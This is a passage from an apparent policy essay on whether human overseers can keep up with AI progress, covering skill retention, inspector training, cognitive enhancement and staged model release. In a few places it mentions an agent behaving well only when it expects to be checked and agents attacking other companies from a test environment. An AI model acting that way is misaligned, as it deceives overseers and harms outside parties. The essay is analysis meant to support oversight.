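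Yao also describes a 2022 study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool paid less attention, deferred to it and stopped improving. An overseer whose AI is nearly always right is tempted to rely on it in the same way.

David Autor and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms to test what people retain after several months of AI use. They gave some of the lawyers an AI tool. The registered design, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, included critiquing existing drafts as well as writing new ones. According to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), the tool raised the quality of the lawyers' work by about a third of a standard deviation, and junior lawyers gained the most. Three months later, all the lawyers worked without AI. Senior lawyers who had used the tool did 0.45 standard deviations better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had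 used it showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly.

This is a problem for a company that wants to train new overseers quickly. Newcomers may improve the most while they have AI but, on average, be no better without it. Experts, who need training least, may learn the most from AI.

Other evidence suggests that workers can retain what they learn from AI. At a call centre, workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster when it was down than they had before they got it. The assistant may have shown them good replies they could reuse, whereas the Turkish students got answers to problems that would not come up again.

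The difference between useful and harmful AI practice also seems to appear over several years. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The data don't record who used AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt with fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed these signs more strongly by one standard deviation gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6 percent of the average gain.

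There was no clear relationship among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Newer members of that group who moved towards the pattern tended to do better in the AI-free finals. Serious competitors may use AI to practise harder, while others may use it to avoid practising. But these are only correlations, and some users may have turned to AI because they were already struggling.

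Newcomers also need real work to learn from. When robotic surgery arrived, the expert at the controls could do most of an operation alone, and trainees lost much of their practice, though some found their own ways to learn. The same could happen in AI research if automation leaves researchers with less hands-on work, as Chan and colleagues warn. A company might therefore have to reserve some research for people, even where AI would be faster, so that its future overseers learn how the work goes wrong.

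### How mathematicians absorb AI results

Mathematicians have had to learn from many AI results in 2026. One concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which said that if a map built from polynomials has the same non-zero Jacobian determinant everywhere, another such map must reverse it. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, although brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

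Verifying the counterexample means calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. A student with algebra software could do this without learning why such a map exists or how anyone might have thought of it. Working that out is a separate, slower task, which is presumably why Tao called the post a digestion.

Overseers can often confirm that an AI's result is correct without understanding why. A company that wants to use a theorem, for example, needs to know only that it is true. But if an AI proposes a new way to train models to be honest, and it works on today's model, someone also has to understand why it works, because whether it will work on the next model depends on that.

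Understanding takes far more expert time than verification. If a specialist needed a week to absorb each of OpenAI's 722 October papers, which is optimistic for long proofs, one person would need about 14 years to absorb them all. Fourteen people could do it in a year if each paper went to someone who knew its field.

Mathematics can absorb results this quickly because it already has thousands of specialists. The five experts who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof had decades of experience, and a new mathematician usually needs a doctorate before doing similar work. AI oversight is a much younger field with far fewer experienced people.

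### How long it takes to qualify an inspector

Older fields of inspection have had to train their specialists deliberately. In the United States, a new nuclear inspector takes about two years to qualify fully, and a bank examiner about three to five. Both usually start with a relevant degree, then take courses and exams and work alongside experienced inspectors before they can lead an inspection.

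AI could change a great deal in that time. The table shows how much METR's time horizon would grow while a trainee was learning, at the current pace and at the slower pace of 2019 to 2025:

| Length of training | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 11 times |
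| 4 years | 10,000 times | 120 times |

The four-year figures aren't forecasts, since few trends last that long at such a rate. But even at the slower pace, someone who began a two-year course today would finish when AI could do tasks about eleven times as long as it can now. Trainee nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because reactors change little during their training. People training to oversee AI would do better to study subjects that stay useful, such as statistics and experimental design, than the behavior of one model.

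The need for teachers also limits how fast the number of overseers can grow. Suppose each qualified overseer trains *k* newcomers at a time, the course takes *T* years and nobody leaves. Each course then multiplies the number of overseers by 1 + *k*:

yearly growth = (1 + k)^(1/T)

If each overseer trains one person at a time and the course takes two years, the number of overseers grows by 41 percent a year. The earlier calculation of oversight capacity assumed 50 percent growth, which would require a course of about 20 months. For growth in the number of overseers alone to match the growth of the time horizon, the number would have to rise tenfold a year, and the course could last only 3.6 months.

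AI tutors could help most by replacing scarce teachers, as chess computers replaced scarce opponents. If they let each overseer supervise five trainees and cut the course to a year, the number of overseers could grow sixfold a year. At that rate, a thousand overseers would become 216,000 in three years, but companies would run out of suitable recruits well before then. So faster training could relieve the shortage for a year or two, but it couldn't match the current growth of AI for long.

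### Training people to find an AI's faults

People in the trials of tutoring and skill loss learned physics, mathematics, surgery, law and programming. None of the trials trained people to find an AI's faults and then tested them without help. Shen and Tamkin came closest, since their quiz tested skills that a code reviewer needs, but their programmers were learning a library, not how to review code. In some experiments on AI assistance, people were told after each question whether they had been right, but these experiments aimed to improve the answers people gave with AI and didn't test what they could do alone afterwards.

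A direct test would be fairly simple. A company could randomly choose half of a group of reviewers and train them for a month on AI-written work with known faults, while the others carried on as usual. It would test everyone without AI at the end of the month and again three months later, using work from a newer model as well. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of *d* standard deviations:

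n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

A trial would need 64 people per group to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation, and 400 per group to detect one of 0.2 standard deviations. The largest AI companies have enough engineers for the smaller trial.

Such training could give overseers the quick feedback that makes games easy to learn from. An AI could write thousands of experiments, each with a different hidden mistake, and tell trainees within seconds whether they had found it. The AI would need instructions to let trainees search before it revealed the mistake, as the Harvard tutor let students attempt a problem first. The training should also include plenty of experiments without mistakes, so that trainees don't learn to report one every time. Like any test with planted mistakes, it would cover only known kinds.

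## Could cognitive enhancement arrive in time?

Cognitive enhancement would improve the abilities overseers bring to every subject, whereas training gives them knowledge and practice in a particular one. An overseer with better memory and reasoning would still have that advantage when the next model made new kinds of mistakes. *Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009) defines enhancement as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities, such as attention, memory and reasoning. This definition includes caffeine and schooling as well as gene therapy and brain implants.

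Today's cognitive enhancements have small effects, and those that might have large effects don't exist yet. The most promising of these would work only on people who haven't been born.

### The case for making people smarter first

The best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if companies use present methods to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, it would kill everyone. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, proposes shutting down frontier AI development and investing in making humans smarter, among other options. Smarter researchers would then work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what its makers intend.

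Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment researchers today are no better at telling a real solution from an imagined one than the alchemists, who sincerely thought they were close to making gold. Experiments usually correct such errors in science, but a failed superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and they hope that people one or two steps beyond him would notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting bad ideas to work.

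Yudkowsky and Soares object to companies asking an AI to solve alignment instead, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and people couldn't check its answer. They therefore make AI progress depend on human ability far more directly than the pacing essays of 2026 do. But they want a halt rather than a slower pace, and they want enhanced people to design a safe system, which is harder than reviewing one.

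Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on the subject, surveys the possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). The goal is to produce many people seven standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of 205 on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. By Benson-Tilsen's figures, one person in a billion reaches six standard deviations by chance and one in a trillion reaches seven, so about eight people alive today would be at six and probably none at seven.

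One general reason to expect cognitive enhancement to be difficult is that if a simple change to the brain made people smarter without drawbacks, evolution would probably have produced it already. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law and lists ways around it. For example, some drawbacks that mattered to our ancestors no longer do. A brain that used more energy would have been a burden when food was scarce, but most people today could easily eat enough to support one.

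### Stimulants and modafinil

Drugs are the quickest method, since a pill works within hours. Bostrom and Sandberg describe experiments in which modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, improved healthy people's working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The gains were larger on harder tasks and among people who started with lower scores.

Later evidence suggests that the overall effect is small. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled experiments that gave healthy adults a single dose of a drug or a placebo. Modafinil improved performance on cognitive tests by 0.12 standard deviations, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved it by 0.21. Dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. An average person would move from the 50th percentile to about the 55th with modafinil and the 58th with methylphenidate.

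Most of these tests measure one ability at a time, while an overseer has to combine several. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) used a more demanding task, the knapsack problem. Each item had a weight and a value, and people had to choose the most valuable combination that stayed under a weight limit. Each extra item doubles the number of possible combinations, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Forty volunteers attempted such problems on four occasions, after taking modafinil, methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or a placebo.

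The drugs made people work harder without making them more likely to find the best selection. They made more moves and took longer, about 50 percent longer on methylphenidate, but each move achieved less. People who had been more productive than average on the placebo tended to be less productive than average on methylphenidate. Companies presumably choose overseers who are already good at such work, so these drugs may help them least.

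Franke and colleagues (2017) had 39 chess players play more than 3,000 fifteen-minute games against a computer after taking modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo. The drugs made no clear difference across all games, because players thought for longer and lost more games on time. When the researchers adjusted for this, modafinil raised scores by about 15 percent and methylphenidate by about 13 percent. A reviewer with a week to study one important result might benefit in the same way, but one with a long queue of code changes might only work more slowly.

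Modafinil has a clearer use when people are tired. Bostrom and Sandberg cite studies in which it improved the attention of sleep-deprived doctors and pilots. Over 24 hours it also worked better than naps, though naps worked better over 48. The drug could help a team that has to investigate an incident overnight, but for routine review, letting people sleep would be simpler.

Even a much better drug would not buy much time. Suppose one made every overseer 10 percent more productive. If demand for oversight grows about tenfold a year, as the earlier calculation assumed, the gain would cover only 15 days of growth:

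log(1.1) ÷ log(10.1) = 0.041 years

A drug that doubled everyone's productivity would cover 3.6 months of growth in demand. Any one-time enhancement has this limitation, because demand keeps growing afterward.

### Brain stimulation, mental exercises and school

Some devices pass a weak electric current through the scalp to make brain cells more or less likely to fire. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled studies that gave healthy adults a single session of steady current and found no reliable effect on cognition. Repeated sessions of alternating current look more promising. Grover and colleagues (2022) reported that four days of this stimulation improved word recall in people aged 65 and over for at least a month. But the participants' memory may already have been declining, and recalling lists of words is a small part of oversight.

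Brain training also has narrow effects. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled studies of working-memory exercises and found that people improved at the exercises and at similar tasks, but not at reasoning in general. Older memory techniques are similarly limited. In the method of loci, a person imagines walking through a building and leaving an object in each room as a reminder. Memory champions use it to learn long sequences of numbers, but Bostrom and Sandberg note that such techniques don't seem to help with complex everyday activities.

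Schooling has the best-supported lasting effect on IQ. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. More intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, which would exaggerate the effect in a simple comparison, so the meta-analysis used studies that could separate the effect of schooling from this tendency. Studies that compared people who went to school before and after a government raised the leaving age found a gain of about 2 points per year.

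Most of these extra years came in childhood or adolescence, and overseers usually have a degree already, so another year at university might do less for their general ability. They also wouldn't be reviewing anything that year. They would probably gain more from what they studied than from the IQ points.

### Connecting brains to computers

Brain implants record the electrical activity of nerve cells and translate it into commands. The company Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people had enrolled in its trials. They have conditions such as paralysis and use the implant to move a cursor or type by thinking about moving. Other groups are trying to restore speech. In 2023 Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produced 62 words a minute through an implant, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. These trials restore part of a lost ability,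 and none measures whether an implant makes a healthy person think better.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2025) estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, which is a reason to doubt that a faster connection between brain and computer would help. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Memory champions and video-game players reach similar rates, although the senses take in around a billion bits per second.

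If Zheng and Meister are right, an overseer can read an agent's log only as fast as they can understand it, so an implant that delivered the log faster would not help. Their figure measures what people produce, so it may miss some of the thinking that leads there. But it does cover the judgement an overseer has to give on each piece of work.

Benson-Tilsen reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Nobody knows how to write software that would process a brain's signals usefully and return the result in a form the brain could use. Connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, either between two people or between distant parts of one brain, might work better because nerve cells can already organise themselves around new connections. About half of the human brain is white matter, the wiring between regions, compared with a tenth in rodents, which suggests that long-distance connections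 matter a great deal for thinking.

Benson-Tilsen estimates that a major cognitive improvement within one brain would need more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes kill more nerve cells than they record from. In a 2026 *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen says each tenfold increase in electrode count may take several years. At least two such increases would be needed before anyone could test the idea.

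### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Parents can then choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom worked out how much this could achieve in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). The expected gain is:

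gain = i × s

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the predicted IQs among one couple's embryos, and *i* is how many standard deviations the best embryo lies above their average. Shulman and Bostrom set *s* at 7.5 points, a choice that *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes as conservative. For ten embryos, *i* is about 1.54, so the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or 11.5 points. The same formula gives these results for other numbers:

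| Number of embryos | Expected gain from choosing the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points |

Selecting from a hundred embryos instead of ten adds only about 7 IQ points, and the next tenfold increase adds less. The typical number in IVF is around five, according to Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*.

Shulman and Bostrom's figures also assume a very good polygenic score. Siblings share much of their DNA, so their scores vary less than those of unrelated people, by a factor of about √2. If *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ, then:

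s = r × 15 ÷ √2

A gain of 7.5 points requires an *r* of about 0.71, meaning the score explains half of the variance in IQ. Real scores explain much less. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points with the technology of the time. Gwern calculated a gain of about 3 points for the best of ten embryos using the best score of 2016, and put the limit for scores based on common variants at about 9 points.

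Scores have improved since then. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates a gain of 6 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, but notes that a person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart typically differ by 8 points. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) compared siblings and found an association of about 0.45 between a new score and general ability, after correcting for errors in short tests. The formula above would turn that into a gain of about 7 points. The score is part of a commercial product, and Live Science (2026) reports that companies selling embryo selection face little pressure to disclose the studies behind their services.

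All these gains are averages, and individual results vary widely. Karavani and colleagues checked a score for height against 28 real families with grown-up children. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of them. The best embryo may also fail to survive freezing or to implant. When Gwern accounted for these losses in two groups of real IVF patients, the expected gain fell to 0.39 points in one and 0.68 in the other.

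### Repeating the selection

A single round of selection wouldn't produce the researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. Shulman and Bostrom expected it to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They saw much more potential in repeating it in the laboratory, which they called iterated embryo selection:

1. Scientists select the embryos with the highest scores.
2. They take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less.
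3. They combine these eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. They repeat the process until the genetic changes are large enough, and only then implant an embryo.

Ten rounds of selection would take about five years, rather than the two or three centuries needed for ten human generations. Benson-Tilsen calculates that methods of this kind, using existing polygenic scores, could add about 50 IQ points by combining enough favourable variants in one embryo.

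Benson-Tilsen calls the second step the main bottleneck. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that determine which genes are active, and an embryo needs the right marks to develop normally. Nobody yet knows how to produce them reliably in human cells. Gwern expects developing the whole process to take more than ten years, and expects it to cost between $1 million and $100 million at first. At that price, embryos might have to come from a shared pool of donors, so the children could be unrelated to the parents who raised them.

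A child must then grow up, and one from an embryo chosen early in 2027 would turn 25 in 2052. A commenter on *New cause area*, a proposal to fund this work, likewise estimates a delay of 20 to 25 years before such a child becomes an active researcher. Even if AI progress slowed so much that METR's time horizon doubled only every two years, instead of every 3.6 months, AI could by 2052 do tasks almost 6,000 times as long as in 2027.

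Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic methods would be almost useless if dangerous AI arrived within 15 years, but doubts that anyone can be confident it will. Benson-Tilsen thinks current AI mostly copies human knowledge and has little ability to form new concepts. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are strong evidence against this view. For instance, Fable could not have copied its counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, because nobody had found one before.

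Benson-Tilsen also argues that the work is worthwhile even if the odds are poor. Suppose AI capable of taking over the world has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year. The chance that it hasn't arrived after 25 years is 0.95²⁵, or 28 percent. If smarter people could remove the danger after 40 years instead of 50, the risk would fall by about 5 percentage points. At a yearly chance of 10 percent, the chance that it hasn't arrived after 25 years is only 7 percent, and removing the danger ten years sooner would reduce the risk by about 1 point. These reductions may justify the research, but at either rate the children would usually arrive too late.

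### Editing the brains of adults

Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Denecke and Korpan argued in 2023 that an adult might significantly raise their own intelligence this way, and Yudkowsky and Soares include the article in the reading list of *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*. Before it could work, scientists would have to solve several problems:

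- They would need to know which variants cause higher intelligence. A polygenic score can use variants that merely tend to occur alongside the ones that matter, but an editor has to change the right ones.
- The editing molecules would have to get past the barrier that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. A contributor to *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* points out that they would then have to alter billions of cells, whereas an embryo can start from a single edited cell.
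- Each cell would need many edits, and current editors sometimes damage DNA.
- The changes would have to affect a brain that has already developed. Many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults, and some periods when the brain learns most easily have passed.

Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit for this method is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. No experiment supports that figure yet.

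Testing would be slow as well. Researchers studying genes can use data from people who are already alive, but a new treatment for adults yields data only from people who have received it. Those people might need a year or more to learn to use any new ability, and researchers could mistake the effect of practice on the tests for a real gain. Animal studies can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it improves human reasoning. Benson-Tilsen expects adult methods to take decades unless there is an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

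Even a successful treatment wouldn't turn someone into an expert. In the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's overview, one commenter suggests that an adult who suddenly became two standard deviations smarter might still need about ten years to master a new field. Experienced overseers would need less time, which is a reason to offer them the treatment first.

### Effect and delay compared

| Method | Effect in healthy people | Delay before it helps overseers | Strength of evidence |
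|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 0.12 standard deviations on tests | Hours | Fairly strong for single doses |
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 standard deviations on tests | Hours | Fairly strong for single doses, but no gain on knapsack problems |
| One session of steady electrical stimulation | No reliable gain | Less than a day | Moderate, from many small studies |
| Working-memory exercises | Better at similar tasks only | Weeks | Fairly strong |
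| Schooling | 1 to 5 IQ points per year | A year or more | Strong for young people, weak for graduates |
| Brain implants | None measured | Probably decades | None on healthy people's thinking |
| Editing adult brains | None measured; optimistic limit of 30 to 45 points | Probably decades | Theory only |
| Choosing the best of ten embryos | About 3 to 7 points predicted, before losses in IVF | About 25 years | Indirect, from existing families |
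| Iterated embryo selection | None measured; about 50 points predicted | 35 years or more | Theory only |

Combining these methods may not increase their benefits either. Bostrom and Sandberg describe a study in which rats remembered more after taking a drug or living in a more stimulating cage, but gained nothing extra from both.

No method is both quick and powerful. A company could try the quick ones now, but they would barely affect how fast AI could safely advance. The powerful ones would help only if AI progress were halted for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that their plan can't run alongside AI development, because they think enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on alignment and couldn't win a race against companies building ordinary AI. If iterated selection took 10 years to develop, the children took 25 to grow up and the research took another 10, the halt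 would have to last about 45 years.

AI could shorten part of this delay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that specialised AI for biology might speed up the development of treatments. But AI can't make children grow up faster, so genetic methods would still take more than two decades. AI could speed up methods for adults more, since most of their delay is research.

Benson-Tilsen sees enhancement as both a reason for a pause and something that requires one. A pause without a long-term plan only postpones the danger, and bringing a lasting solution forward by a year is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. But a shorter pause could also be used to train overseers and develop better tests of AI, which would help them within a few years.

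### Safety, consent and unequal access

Stronger enhancement methods carry greater risks. Bostrom and Sandberg report that modafinil appears to have small side effects and little risk of dependence. An implant requires brain surgery, and a faulty gene edit might be impossible to reverse. Nobody knows how using iterated selection to push a trait far beyond its natural range would affect health or personality. Benson-Tilsen caps the target at seven standard deviations partly for this reason.

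Adults can consent to a treatment, though an employer that wanted sharper reviewers might pressure them. An embryo can't consent. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents could also select for good health and sanity, which might improve the child's life but isn't consent. The child might also grow up knowing that their genes were chosen so that they would work on AI. Supporters could reduce that problem by offering the technology to all parents and letting the children choose their own careers.

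Some critics object to the whole idea, including Truthdig in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. Historical eugenics programmes sterilised people by force, while the current proposals rely on parents' choices. But even free choices could create a genetic elite if only the rich could afford the technology. Gwern predicts that if today's IVF patients could select among hundreds of embryos for intelligence alone, their children would dominate the next generation's top positions. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be available to everyone, but expects it to be expensive at first.

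### Could anyone trust the enhanced overseers?

Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner, a possibility Benson-Tilsen takes seriously in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026; HIA is human intelligence amplification). New ideas are the main constraint on basic AI research, so smarter people could speed it up greatly. Regulation depends more on explaining the danger, negotiating and waiting for officials to act, and extra intelligence may speed these up less. High pay at AI companies would also attract many of these smarter researchers.

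Benson-Tilsen had replied to some of these concerns in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). Smarter AI researchers might understand the danger sooner, and people would have less reason to gamble on AI if human scientists were already curing diseases quickly. The essay also applies the reversal test, which is associated with Bostrom. Few people think making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. But someone who believes that intelligence speeds up AI research more than safety would reject the first premise, since a less intelligent humanity might never have built dangerous AI.

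Enhanced overseers could also seek power for themselves. Readers of Yudkowsky's work have asked why anyone who fears a smarter machine should be comfortable with people with an IQ of 300 who still want status. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that modestly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and that ordinary people have some ability to recognise who is kind. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and have them work in a well-designed institution. They accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but think it would be easier to prevent than the takeover they expect from AI.

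Overseers with small cognitive enhancements would be easier to check than those with large ones. If an overseer is only slightly more able than their colleagues, the colleagues can still check most of the overseer's reasoning. But if only a few people with an IQ of 205 could understand an AI, everyone else would have to take their word that it was safe, and would need some way to tell whether they were honest and right.

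## Does releasing AI in stages let overseers catch up?

No form of cognitive enhancement is both quick and powerful, so for now overseers have to work with roughly the abilities they have. Staged release is meant to give them more time, so they can use each release to prepare for the next.

Staged releases in 2019 and 2026 gave people time to study misuse, find software flaws and build filters. But the restrictions mostly applied to the public, so companies could still use new models in their own research. Anthropic proposed waiting periods in November 2026 to address this, and current estimates suggest they would slow AI progress by weeks or months.

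### What a developer can hold back

Developers can stage access in four ways:

| What the developer limits | Example | What overseers can learn before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | The public gets a small version first | How people misuse the weaker version, and which harms grow with size |
| User group | Security teams get access before everyone else | What skilled users can do with the model, and which safeguards fail |
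| Autonomy | An agent must ask before it changes anything | How often its proposals are wrong, and whether people notice |
| Internal use | Staff may test a model but not use it to build the next one | How the model behaves inside the company's own systems |

A stage is useful only if someone collects evidence during it and the next stage resembles it. Suppose a hospital tests an agent that manages appointments. For a month the agent proposes changes and a receptionist reviews each one. She rejects three in a thousand, so the hospital lets the agent act alone. But that rate counts only the mistakes she noticed, and after approving several hundred good proposals she may have stopped reading them carefully. An agent that behaves well only when it predicts that someone will check its work would also have passed the trial.

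### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user types, in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only the smallest of four versions and released the others over the next nine months. Parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, are a rough measure of its size:

| Release | Parameters | Time since the previous release |
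|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Nearly 3 months |
| August 2019 | 774 million | Over 3 months |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | About 2½ months |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports what OpenAI and outside researchers learned about GPT-2 while it was being released in stages. In surveys run by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of news stories the model had written. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small last increase suggested that publishing the largest model would not make fake news much more convincing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent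 of the largest model's text, but thought it too unreliable to use alone.

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse before the final release. This was weak reassurance, because the public had only had the smaller versions and covert propaganda is hard to spot. It was also impossible to tell whether the delay had prevented harm. The software company Salesforce published CTRL, a language model of similar size, all at once in September 2019, but that could not show what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 in February.

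OpenAI also didn't control how long the interval lasted. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This made a model of that size publicly available more than two months before OpenAI released its own.

OpenAI switched to staging releases by user group with GPT-3 in 2020. It kept the model on its own servers and admitted customers from a waiting list until November 2021. A company that keeps a model on its servers can cut off a customer's access, which it can't do once the customer has downloaded the model.

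### Mythos and Fable in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical software. The company wanted defenders to have the model before attackers did. According to TechSpot, about 150 organisations took part and reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. They then had to repair the flaws, which can take much longer than finding them.

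On 9 June Anthropic released a public version. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for such a release. It now sold the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for everyone, and as Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, for the organisations that already had the preview.

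Anthropic spent much of the interval working on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, for instance, an older and weaker model answers instead of Fable. Anthropic reports that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The company deliberately made the classifiers broad, so they also caught harmless questions and sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. It planned to turn off the biology classifier, but not the cybersecurity one, for selected biomedical researchers. A developer can therefore stage a model's release differently for different subjects.

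Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. A thousand hours is about half a year of full-time work for one person, and 10,000 users who each tried for an hour on release day would put in ten times as much. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every jailbreak, so it keeps customers' traffic for 30 days to help staff investigate attacks.

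The interval therefore reduced the harm outsiders could do, but it did less to help people judge the model itself. Anthropic's alignment assessment, which found little misbehaviour, and the new filters were both automated.

Other restrictions in 2026 had no fixed end. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) recounts that OpenAI reportedly called off a release in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Like the conditional rule, Anthropic's pause ends when a standard is met, but that standard applies to the classifiers, so the pause can end without overseers becoming any more capable.

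### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner (2025) calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". At first, only one or two companies can build a model with the new capability. As methods improve and computing gets cheaper, many others can do so. Toner argues that trying to stop this spread permanently is a mistake, and that society should use the buffer to strengthen its defences.

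How much people can do in that time depends on what they have to change. A bank can install a software update within days if somebody has written one. A hospital may need years to replace a scanner whose manufacturer no longer exists. Regulators can use the time to try a model and learn how it fails, but they would not have time to train an inspector from scratch.

The extra time from a staged release ends when any developer offers a similar capability without restrictions, as Gokaslan and Cohen did with their copy of GPT-2. According to Parekh (2026), who summarizes Amodei's essay in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Amodei thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. One company can therefore give everyone else perhaps a few months to adapt by holding back, or up to a year if all the American companies do the same.

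### The company's own use

A company can still use a model that it keeps from the public. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies from inside a test environment, so a slower public release would not have prevented the attack. Anthropic's model already writes most of the code that the company merges. If a company delayed a model's release by a year, it could use the model during that year to help build its successors, perhaps with computing power that would otherwise have served customers.

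Companies can also restrict use by their own staff. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei wants a law to require similar restraint. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models, and a government agency could make this period much longer.

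Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company may lengthen this period over time. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Parekh also reports that safety and security staff may use the new model immediately. During the two weeks, engineers could therefore ask the model to search the company's code for weaknesses but not to design the next training run.

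Work that helps overseers may be hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. For example, a faster way to test models helps both people who look for dangerous behaviour and people who want higher scores.

The definition of a new model also matters, because if a company improves its AI in many small steps, no single step may be large enough to start the waiting period. A *deployment lag* avoids this problem. Under the version in elifland and romeo (2026), *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a company may do AI research only with models no more capable than those it had trained some months earlier. This limit rises automatically over time, whereas a *freeze* holds it at a chosen level of capability.

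A lag or a freeze can cover only internal use or customers' use as well. If it covers only internal use, customers, possibly including competitors, may do AI research with a model that the company's own researchers can't use for that purpose. In the comparison, lags and freezes rate about as high as caps on the computing power used for capabilities research, or slightly lower.

### How much delay would a wait cause?

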